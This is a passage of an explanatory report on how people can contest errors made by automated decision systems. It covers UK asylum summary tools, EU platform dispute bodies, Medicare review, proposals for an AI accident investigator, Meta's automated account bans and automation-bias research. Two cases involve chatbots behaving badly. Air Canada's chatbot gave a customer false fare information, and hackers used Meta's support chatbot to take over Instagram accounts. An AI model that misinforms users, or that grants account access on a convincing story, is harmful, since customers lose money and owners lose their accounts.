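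EU law requires part of this procedure. Article 73(6) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, applies after the provider of a high-risk system has reported a serious incident. Other paragraphs set deadlines for that report. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. It must inform them before doing any investigation that alters the system in a way that "may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

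This bar exists because a vendor that patched its date code on the first afternoon might stop the harm but could also destroy the only version that showed what went wrong. Testing a saved copy or suspending the tool should be fine, since neither changes the original. The provider must inform the authorities before making a change like that patch, but it does not have to wait for their approval.

Article 73(6) requires less than supporters of investigating the whole system want. It binds the provider but not the employer that holds the applications. It requires corrective action but does not mention searching past decisions or notifying the people affected. A provider could therefore comply by repairing its tool, even if every wrongly rejected applicant remained rejected.

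### Errors in the Home Office's asylum summaries

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, for example, samples its AI errors but does not look for everyone affected. It uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search and summarise information about applicants' home countries. It extended the interview tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the digital rights charity Open Rights Group on 12 October 2026, followed a six-month investigation based on parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests.

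Home Office specialists checked 203 interview summaries between April and July. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the initial assessment. The specialists rechecked 56 summaries and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the 203. The charity estimated that the department handled about 70,000 cases in those months, so the specialists checked about 0.3%. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

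A 0.3% sample can still give a useful estimate. Its accuracy depends mostly on how many summaries the specialists checked and how they chose them. If they chose at random, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 203), or about six percentage points. The true initial failure rate would then lie between roughly 16% and 28%. With one summary for each of 70,000 cases, that means roughly 11,500 to 19,500 failures. If the specialists picked summaries that already looked doubtful, these figures would be too high.

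The sample is therefore large enough to reveal a common problem but much too small for rare ones. If the tool confused the applicant with a relative in one interview out of 1,000, about 70 people would be affected, but 203 random summaries would have only an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰³) of including even one such case. The specialists would need to check about 3,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

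A sample of this size also can't show much about small groups. If 2% of applicants speak a particular language, about four of the 203 summaries would come from their interviews. Even if the tool failed twice as often for them, the specialists would expect only one or two failures among those four and couldn't distinguish that from bad luck. The sample identifies only the failures within it, so caseworkers can't use it to decide which other summaries to distrust.

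Illingworth reports that under the scoring method, a summary fails if specialists find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. The specialists also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score for that alone doesn't fail it, so a summary could leave out a threat against the applicant's family and still pass.

That makes the failure rate hard to compare with the department's earlier pilot, in which specialists removed 9% of summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The later rates are significantly higher, as the charity says, but the two checks used different tests. The pilot and live use differ more clearly in how summaries are checked. Specialists reviewed every pilot summary before use, according to the department's evaluation, as quoted in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025). In live use, nearly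 all summaries reach caseworkers without that review.

The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. It also said that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). In *Asylum*, a minister's answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) added that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document.

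A failed summary does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision, because a caseworker who reads the full transcript could notice the error. The sampling figures don't show how often this happens. The department's pilot found that caseworkers with summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. Illingworth takes this as a sign that the summary partly replaces the transcript. The summary might also help caseworkers read the same pages more efficiently, but the department would have to test whether they still catch the errors.

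The department set up an inbox for caseworkers to report bad summaries, but Illingworth found that it received only seven reports in four months. If the failure rate in the sample is even roughly right, caseworkers either did not notice most bad summaries or did not report them. Many also leave before they have seen enough cases to recognise a pattern. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the government's borders inspector (ICIBI), examined how the department managed the quality of its decisions in 2025. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the inspector found annual turnover of 42.2% among decision-makers and recommended stronger systems for feedback and learning lessons. The Home Office accepted the recommendation.

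Applicants know best what they said in their interviews, but they can't check the summary for mistakes because the Home Office does not show it to them or tell them that it used AI. The search tool gets even less scrutiny. Open Rights Group found no quality check on the text it generates, and a minister confirmed in August that testing of the tool had ended.

The charity wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. A review of past cases would go further by comparing the summaries with the interview transcripts and reopening refusals where an error might have affected the decision. The Home Office already holds the transcripts, so it could begin with the 45 summaries that failed its own specialists' review.

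## The case for investigators outside the organisation

Even a capable internal team works for the organisation whose error it is investigating. Supporters of outside investigation think that someone with no stake in the result should make the final judgement, at least when the organisation refuses to change a decision or the harm is serious.

### Why an internal team may stop too early

Suppose the employer's team suspects that the screening tool misreads dates. If the team confirms this, the employer will have to reopen hundreds of rejections and may owe compensation, and the executive who bought the tool will look careless. If the team decides that one applicant wrote her dates in a confusing way, the matter ends there. This incentive can affect the result even if nobody lies, because the team may stop looking a little early.

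Fear of a lawsuit can make this worse. A lawyer who expects a claim will often advise the employer not to admit fault in writing, and this advice also discourages staff from recording what they find.

Even an honest investigation may help only one firm, because the vendor might repair the tool for the employer that complained and tell nobody else. Twenty other employers might each have seen one or two odd cases and blamed typing errors, whereas an outsider with access to all their files could see the pattern. EU law requires providers of AI systems to investigate their own serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act does not specifically require them to report their findings.

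### Social media disputes under Article 21

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users ask an independent, external dispute body to re-examine a content moderation decision that an online platform has refused to change. Platforms moderate largely by software, so many of these disputes concern automated decisions, although the figures below also include decisions by human moderators.

National regulators have certified eleven out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that all are currently free for users and that the platform pays whether it wins or loses. One of the eleven, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

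Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) explains how a case proceeds. Suppose Instagram suspends a baker's account. She fills in a form, and staff check that the dispute is within the centre's scope, which excludes hacked accounts and copyright. They then ask Instagram for the post that led to the suspension. If Instagram sends it, a reviewer decides whether the platform followed its own rules, interpreted in light of human rights, and tells both sides. If Instagram doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre can make a "default decision" in her favour. When a user complains about content that is still online, reviewers can view it through a link instead.

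A default decision does little to help the baker. Nobody independent has looked at her post, and Instagram does not have to restore the account because the centre's decisions are not binding. The law only requires platforms to engage in good faith.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) says the centre began making default decisions in its first year because some platforms would not send the content. It had issued more than 1,500 decisions by the time of that report. More than three-quarters went in the user's favour, but about two-thirds of those were defaults, according to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. The caseload has since grown quickly. The table combines the centre's report for the year to March 2026 with newer figures from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) and EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches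 in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The columns cover years that overlap by six months, so their figures can't be added together.

| | Year to March 2026 | Year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | more than 24,000 | 43,000 |
| Disputes eligible for review | 12,400 | more than 19,600 |
| Decisions in which reviewers saw the content | 2,907 | nearly 5,000 |
| Reversal rate in those decisions | 59% | 74% |

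The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the review changes in the user's favour. People dispute the decisions that look wrong to them, and some disputes come from campaign groups that collect clear examples of hate speech. A rate of 74% therefore does not mean that platforms get three-quarters of all their decisions wrong.

The rise from 59% is harder to explain. More than 1,000 of the latest cases concerned scams that platforms had left online, and the centre found a breach in 86% of them. If all of these are among the nearly 5,000 decisions, the breach rate in the other cases is roughly (3,700 − 860) ÷ 4,000, or 71%, so scams explain only a small part of the increase. Platforms may also have become less accurate, or users may have become better at choosing cases.

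### How often platforms cooperate

In the year to March 2026, 7,378 of the centre's 10,285 decisions, or 72%, were defaults. Most concerned suspended accounts. The centre had accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspensions but had received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those cases. If that small group is typical, most users who won by default would have lost if the centre had reviewed the content, so the defaults are weak evidence of whether the platforms were right.

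Google, which owns YouTube, has cooperated least. In 2025, YouTube told the news agency AFP that the centre lacked privacy safeguards for sharing users' data (*YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*). The two sides then signed a data-sharing agreement, but in the year to September 2026 the centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

The centre often can't tell whether a platform has carried out a decision. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil society organisations about hateful content, and it knows of only a handful that platforms implemented. In the other cases the platforms rejected the decision or did not reply.

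User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks compliance more closely. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the final result matched the body's recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% of the time at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and have an interest in presenting the system as useful, but these figures do little to support that view.

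According to the same article, User Rights starts by sending the user's explanation to the platform and inviting it to reconsider. Platforms backed down at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, so the prospect of an outside ruling can be enough to get the user a remedy.

### Automatic referral in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance has a stronger version of external review. Medicare is the US public insurance scheme for people over 65 and some disabled people, and Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers that provide its benefits. Suppose software predicts that a stroke patient can recover at home, and her plan refuses to pay for a stay in a rehabilitation hospital. She or her doctor asks the plan to reconsider. If it still refuses, even in part, federal rules require it to send her file to an independent review entity, a contractor hired by the federal Medicare agency. She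 doesn't have to request this second review.

The entity reads the medical records and the plan's reasons, and has doctors judge the medical questions. If it rules for the patient, the plan must cover the treatment and cannot request a hearing to contest the ruling. A patient who loses can ask for a hearing before a judge if enough money is at stake.

A Medicare plan gains little by stalling, because if it misses the deadline for reconsidering a refusal, it must send the case to the independent review entity anyway. In Europe, by contrast, if a platform ignores Appeals Centre Europe, the decision goes against it, but it can ignore that decision too.

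The referral still depends on the patient making the first appeal, which few people do. The entity also decides only whether the plan should cover her treatment, without determining why the software made a poor prediction or how many other patients it affected. Similarly, the tribunal rulings against Robodebt helped only the people who had appealed.

### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

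The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, determine the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent another, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board does not regulate or fine airlines.

After a plane crash, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board secure the wreckage and flight recorders, and interview the crew and air traffic controllers. They bring in technical staff from the airline and the manufacturer, who know the aircraft best, but exclude those companies' lawyers and insurers. If a controller gave a bad instruction, the investigators ask why, as in Leveson's CAST method. The board then publishes the evidence, votes on the probable cause and issues its recommendations. US law keeps the board's report out of lawsuits for damages, which makes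 it easier for an engineer to admit a mistake, though lawyers can still use the underlying facts.

In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington. The final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB (2026). The NTSB could not order anyone to carry them out, but it had a public report and the standing to complain. In a letter that the NTSB (2026) released in February 2026, board members objected that a proposed law would not implement many of the recommendations, including one for the aviation regulator to require collision-warning technology. By late March lawmakers had accepted the board's technical help and revised the bill.

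The episode also shows why the investigator should be separate from the regulator, whose own rules may be part of the problem. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them.

In the hiring case, investigators of this kind would collect the vendor's code and several employers' files. They might recommend that every vendor let applicants pick the month from a menu, but they would not get the applicant her interview. She would need something like the Medicare entity for that, and neither it nor the Article 21 bodies handle job applications.

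### Who wants an AI accident investigator

In June 2023 the technology publication OODA Loop expressed surprise at how rarely the American debate on AI regulation mentioned a review board like the NTSB. Its article *Is It Time for an AI NTSB?* (2023) suggested building on a public database of AI incidents. Researchers and policy groups have since made more detailed proposals. *Beyond Training* endorses the scholar Chatzipanagiotis's proposal for the EU to set up independent authorities to investigate AI incidents and to separate incident reporting from legal liability. In 2026 Machado, Gor and Bilgin of the policy organisation The Future Society proposed a legal right of access to incident data, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026).

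Several American proposals are more modest. The Federation of American Scientists has published a plan for a federal system to collect reports of AI incidents, which would help agencies notice patterns but would not investigate the incidents. A framework for Utah, reported by StateScoop, asks companies in the state's AI testing programme to pledge to publish their investigation findings, as the NTSB does, but the companies would still investigate themselves. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state can approve up to five independent organisations to check whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. These organisations would inspect models rather than investigate accidents.

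Existing collections of AI incidents can't fill the gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares several, including its own. They rely on news articles and other public sources. A news story can report that an agent booked the wrong guesthouse, but it usually doesn't explain what permission the agent had or which step went wrong.

### Access, expertise, cost and binding force

Critics doubt that outsiders could get the evidence. According to *The Law of Stop*, the AI Act's scientific panel can raise concerns about general-purpose models but cannot itself compel access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that if a company refuses access, no one is required to tell Parliament or the public.

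Supporters answer that legislators can change this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators. For the guesthouse booking, that would mean the user's instructions, the agent's steps and what the booking site returned. Investigators should have to keep private information and trade secrets confidential, but the need to protect these is a poor reason to refuse all access, since the Medicare entity already handles medical records.

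Finding investigators with enough expertise is a more serious difficulty. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the comparison with aviation imperfect because AI changes quickly and people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. An AI investigator could borrow engineers from the companies, as the NTSB does, but this would make it somewhat less independent. Many errors need less specialist knowledge, such as the swapped dates, which an ordinary software engineer could find.

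Outside investigation is also slow and expensive. The NTSB is leading or supporting more than 1,000 domestic investigations, according to one of its budget requests, and its *FY2027 Budget Submission* shows that most of its money goes on staff. An investigator of AI errors could not examine every misread CV. It would have to choose faults that are severe, widespread or new, and leave individual complaints to dispute bodies, which can also be slow. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026.

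Sullivan and colleagues, who have worked with platforms through an industry group, think Europe's fees encourage too many disputes. They point to a laboratory game in which Fiala and Husovec simulated content moderation. Adding an outside dispute process made the platform's decisions more accurate, but complainants had to pay a substantial fee, refunded only if they won. In practice, dispute bodies compete for users and so charge them nothing. Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026, when the regulator abolished the fee to remove a barrier to access.

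A refundable fee would deter some weak complaints, but also people with good complaints and little money. The experiment only partly supports the platforms' position, because its rulings were binding. Platforms would have to accept binding rulings as well as the fee to reproduce what Fiala and Husovec tested.

EU lawmakers made Article 21 decisions non-binding because they feared handing the work of courts to private bodies. Medicare avoids part of this problem because the government chooses the reviewer and the patient can then appeal to a judge. The European bodies earn fees from platforms and compete for complainants, which gives them some reason to favour users, so the case for making their rulings final is weaker. A binding decision that either side could challenge in court would be a reasonable compromise.

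The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on 13 November 2026, concluded that the system works but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. On 4 December the Commission asked for public comments on the whole Digital Services Act (DSA), including the dispute bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

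## The case for automated handling and limited duties

Many complaints about automated decisions are simple, and the people making them mainly want a quick answer. Someone who can't reset a password at midnight, or whose record shows an old address, gains little from waiting for a trained reviewer. Supporters of automated handling would let software deal with most complaints and leave people to handle cases that are difficult or could cause serious harm. They would also demand less of an organisation when it has few staff or when little is at stake.

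In the hiring case, a program could compare the applicant's CV with the tool's record, ask her whether 09/02/2024 means 9 February, and reinstate her within minutes. It would treat another applicant with the same dates the same way, whereas two recruiters might treat them differently. Staff could spend the time saved on cases that need medical judgement, such as that of Huang and Grote's vegan patient.

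### What the US Chamber of Commerce asked for

Businesses argued for limited duties when Colorado consulted on its August draft rules. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, written in September for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to drop much of what the draft had added and return to the statute's basic requirement of review by a trained person who can override the decision. Crenshaw did not ask for software to handle most complaints.

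Crenshaw objected that the draft's requirement for an independent reviewer would be difficult for small businesses with limited staff, and perhaps impractical in specialised fields where few people are qualified. In a five-person engineering firm, for example, the partner who rejected a graduate's application may be the only person able to judge it.

The Chamber's other main concerns were cost and delay. A lender might have to hold a refusal open, or a landlord postpone ending a lease, during a 45-day review. Someone could also keep sending new documents to restart the process, so Crenshaw asked for a limit on repeated requests about the same decision. A limit makes sense for someone who resubmits the same evidence, but a strict cap of one request would be unfair to an applicant who asks for a review without giving grounds, loses, and only then learns that the tool misread her dates.

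Crenshaw also objected to a line in the draft that treats a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, because employers might infer that a reviewer who confirms a decision has failed. The Chamber is right about this. If a tool is correct in 95 cases out of 100, a careful reviewer will usually agree with it.

The Chamber wanted lenders that follow existing federal rules on credit refusals to be treated as complying with Colorado's notice rules, so that customers would get one familiar letter instead of two. The securities industry's association had similarly tried to exclude lending decisions from the strongest presumption in favour of review.

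Crenshaw warned that small businesses might give up AI tools or leave the Colorado market, but did not estimate what reviews would cost them. Reviews probably cost small businesses more per case, since they can't spread the cost of training over thousands of decisions. But a wrong rejection by a small employer harms the applicant just as much. If fifty small firms use the same faulty tool and each wrongly rejects two people, a hundred people are harmed. Small firms could share the cost of a reviewer, perhaps through a trade association, and that reviewer would also be independent of the original decision.

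### Whether a reviewer may use AI

The Chamber asked Colorado to remove the ban on automated help during a human review, but the adopted text keeps it. Supporters of a ban worry that the reviewer will repeat the first error. Suppose the recruiter reviewing the applicant's case asks the screening tool to summarise her CV. The tool again reads the month first in her dates and reports four months of experience. The recruiter now seems to have two pieces of evidence against the applicant, although both come from the same mistake.

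Opponents reply that a ban makes reviews slower and can make them worse. Crenshaw pointed to insurance and financial services, where AI-assisted review is standard, and argued that "meaningful" should not mean "exclusively human". A reviewer with an hour to read 600 pages of medical records could easily miss one mention of thalassemia, which a search tool might find in seconds. The tool might miss it too, but the reviewer would have a better chance of finding it with the tool than without it.

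As a compromise, the reviewer could use a second tool that is independent of the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two tools make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 rejected applicants ask for a review, and the first tool wrongly rejected 100 of them. A second tool from another company reads the original CVs and gets one in ten wrong. If its errors are unrelated to the first tool's, it will find about 90 of the 100 mistakes.

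Now suppose that 60 of the 100 mistakes came from swapped dates, and that the second tool also reads the month first. It misses all 60 and finds about 36 of the other 40. It also wrongly queries about 90 of the 900 correct rejections. The reviewer has 126 queries, of which only 36 point to real errors, and has to open the CVs to tell which. A second tool from a different company may still make the same mistake, because both companies may have trained their tools on mostly American documents.

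Even an independent system can't correct a bad rule. Two programs applying Robodebt's averaging method would have calculated the same false debt. A second system also can't supply a fact missing from the file, and it will repeat an input error if it starts from the first tool's record instead of the original documents.

Colorado could therefore have written a narrower ban that bars reviewers from using the system that made the decision, or anything that relies on that system's record, but lets them use other tools to search or translate the original evidence. Reviewers could also write down their own view before seeing a second system's answer, so that the answer can't shape their first reading of the case.

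### Account closures at Meta

Meta has gone much further towards automated handling than the Chamber proposed. In March, Meta (2026) launched an AI support assistant that typically responds in under five seconds, and announced that AI would take over more of the enforcement of its rules. Meta said that in early tests its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It said people would still "play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

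By June, Meta had moved roughly half of its review requests from people to large language models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to automate 90% or more of some categories by the end of the year. The company says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

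That would be a real improvement, but the figure covers only the first decision and doesn't measure how well appeals work. If human reviewers would have made 1,000 wrong removals, the models would make 870, and the users affected would still need a way to get those errors corrected.

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). Meta's only explanation was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". Ault asked for a review, and the chatbot replied that the review had been unsuccessful and the account was permanently disabled. She says she never reached a person, although she paid for a verified account. Meta's website promises subscribers with verified accounts "direct help from human agents through chat and email", as quoted by Global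 News.

*A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts further details from CBC News. Ault learned within minutes of appealing that her case was closed. She then paid US$14.99 for enhanced support and got another chatbot, which ended the conversation because she had reached a limit on support interactions. Meta did not answer CBC and referred The Canadian Press to a post about its support tools. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta admits that support "hasn't always met expectations" and says that AI helps to decide eligible appeals sooner.

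Nobody outside Meta knows whether closing Ault's accounts was an error. She suspects that someone tried to hack her, because she found suspicious login attempts and Meta had linked her phone number to a person in India. The company has not said which rule it thinks she broke. Meta refused her appeal within minutes, which suggests that software made the decision but doesn't prove it.

Many other users tell similar stories. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, received more than 750 eligible public comments for its first case about a disabled account. In the board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), commenters described appeals that seemed to involve no human and paid support that gave no meaningful help. Some said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. People with grievances are the most likely to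 comment, and the board has no authority to treat their complaints as appeals. In this case, the board agreed with Meta's decision to disable the account because the account holder had posted violent threats against a journalist.

The board still had concerns about due process. It called for platforms to let users give written reasons for an appeal, tell them what part automation played, and prioritise human review in edge cases. A supporter of automated handling could accept all of this. But software may have to decide which cases are edge cases, and an account that a hacker has used to post illegal images can look like a clear violation.

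A New Zealand case provides better evidence that appeals have failed. In 2025 the broadcaster RNZ referred 18 disabled accounts to Meta, which restored 15, including some whose owners had already lost an appeal. Half of the users got their accounts back within hours. Meta may have restored a few to avoid bad publicity, and RNZ's sample was small and came from people who had contacted it. Even so, 15 restorations are hard to explain unless the earlier process had missed real errors. The accounts were disabled before Meta launched its support assistant, so these cases can't show whether the assistant has made appeals better or worse.

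The same caution applies to five accounts that The New York Times raised with Meta in July. A company spokesman replied that older tools had banned all five, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). That is a fair defence of the new models' accuracy but a poor one of the appeals process. Hackers had taken over the accounts of one user, Athenia Rodney. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper stepped in.

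*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that unnamed Meta employees have since blamed staff cuts. They told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were struggling and that the AI handled nuance badly, especially outside English. Meta disputes this and again cites its 13% figure. Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide much worse results in particular languages.

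Meta has admitted some automated errors. In October it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that a Meta executive first blamed unusually heavy activity, then said the next day that automated protections had acted wrongly. In Brazil, the electoral court had ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally, and Meta told the court that a human would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. Meta can evidently provide fast human review when it considers the stakes high enough or when a court threatens it with daily fines, but Ault had no such leverage, even though her consulting business depended on her accounts.

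### When a chatbot gives false information

An organisation that automates its complaints channel is still responsible for what the channel tells people. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two full-price flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused a refund.

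In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rivers ruled that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another or to check one against the other. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02.

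The ruling came from a small claims tribunal and, as Business Law Today notes, is not a court decision. Moffatt also had to show that the airline had been careless, that the information was misleading, and that relying on it had cost money. Ault would find it harder to make the same argument about her failed appeal, because she did not lose her accounts by acting on a chatbot's false advice. The ruling helps people misinformed by a chatbot, but it does not give anyone a right to a better answer or to a human review.

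In February 2023 a human representative of Air Canada admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but said only that the airline had noted the problem. The tribunal issued its order a year later.

### Laws that guarantee a human

Opponents of automated handling want the law to guarantee that customers can reach a person. Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, describes how Amy Pollick sought help after hackers took $125 from her PayPal account. The company's chatbot offered four times to connect her to a human. Each time she typed "Yes" and got the same offer.

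In August 2024 the White House said that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, would start writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the bureau never proposed one. The American laws that Elliott lists instead guarantee that a human will take part in certain important decisions. California bars health plans from denying care based on an algorithm alone, and Colorado's right to a review covers only consequential decisions, so neither would help Pollick.

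Elliott proposes that "if you want to talk to a person, you should get a person." This would have spared Pollick the loop, and Ault might at least have learned which rule she had supposedly broken. But Moffatt's experience shows that a conversation is not enough if the employee can't or won't change the decision. A universal right to a person would also take staff away from serious cases to handle password resets, which software can do well.

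Georgia's rules for health insurance divide the work better. From 2027, insurers there may use AI to speed up requests for treatment, but a human must review and approve every refusal. The same rule would suit many complaints. Software could grant the easy ones at once, and a person would look at each of the others before it was refused.

It would work less well for closed accounts, because a wrong approval can also do harm. In May hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web. If software can give an account to anyone with a convincing story, a thief can use that software as easily as the owner can. When ownership is in doubt, a person should check approvals as well as refusals, even though this loses much of the speed that makes automation attractive.

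## Do human reviewers find the errors?

Georgia's rule that a human must approve every refusal of treatment protects patients only if that person notices the wrong refusals. In experiments, people who checked AI output were fairly poor at finding errors, but they almost always judged suggestions that nobody had yet disputed. Reviewing a complaint is a different task, and people may do it better.

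### Automation bias before and after a complaint

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, attributes two kinds of mistake to automation bias, which is trusting a machine's output too readily. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as a recruiter would by rejecting the applicant because the tool's output is "4 months". They make errors of omission when they miss something the system didn't flag, as a caseworker would by overlooking a threat to an asylum seeker's family because the AI summary left it out.

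People follow wrong advice from AI systems because they overlook signs of an error or think the system judges better than they do, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The strength of this tendency seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

A recruiter who approves rejections before they go out sees many outputs, most of them correct, and rarely has information that contradicts them. After a complaint, the recruiter knows that an applicant disputes the result and often has the applicant's explanation and documents. Cases that lead to complaints are also more likely than others to involve errors, and this alone makes a reviewer's objections more reliable.

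In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Suppose a recruiter does equally well with 1,000 rejections, of which 50 are wrong. The recruiter catches 22 of the errors but also objects to 95 correct rejections, so fewer than one objection in five is justified. Now suppose 1,000 rejected applicants complain and half of them are right. The same recruiter catches 220 errors and wrongly reverses 50 decisions, so about four reversals in five are justified, but 280 people with valid complaints still lose.

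A complaint might raise the 44%, because the recruiter would know where to look. It might also lower the figure, because by then the employer has committed to the decision and would have to admit a mistake to reverse it. Research on oversight has mostly not studied this question. The EDPS, for example, limited its analysis to people who monitor a system in real time and can step in before its output takes effect.

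### How often people correct wrong output

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Workers spotted 82% of the figures with mistakes such as confused digits, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They spotted only 31% of the errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the task's rules, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

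A date with the day and month swapped is probably more like the errors that most workers missed. A recruiter who compares the tool's record with the CV will see the same digits in both, and will notice the mistake only by checking which number is the month.

Wrong advice can also lead reviewers to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

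*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate about 7% of the time, similar to the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own.

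The design of the experiments may explain part of the difference. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Rosbach's experts had already judged every image without help. The two studies also measured different things, so neither figure is a general rate of automation bias.

AI advice improved the pathologists' accuracy overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a similar split in a simulation with 223 health professionals, where correct advice helped them greatly but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were without any. An organisation can therefore gain from AI on average while its reviewers get worse at the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the cases behind all valid complaints about its errors.

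Larger errors are also easier to catch. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was two points off, but 55% when it was four points off. A recruiter might question a record of four months for someone with a long CV, but accept a record of eleven months when the true figure is twelve.

### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a model that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people to play job and loan applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train "generic" models, which took account of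 gender and nationality, and "fair" models, which did not.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 received no AI advice, 474 received advice from a fair model and 477 received advice from a generic one. They earned more if an applicant they chose did well. The researchers told those using a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

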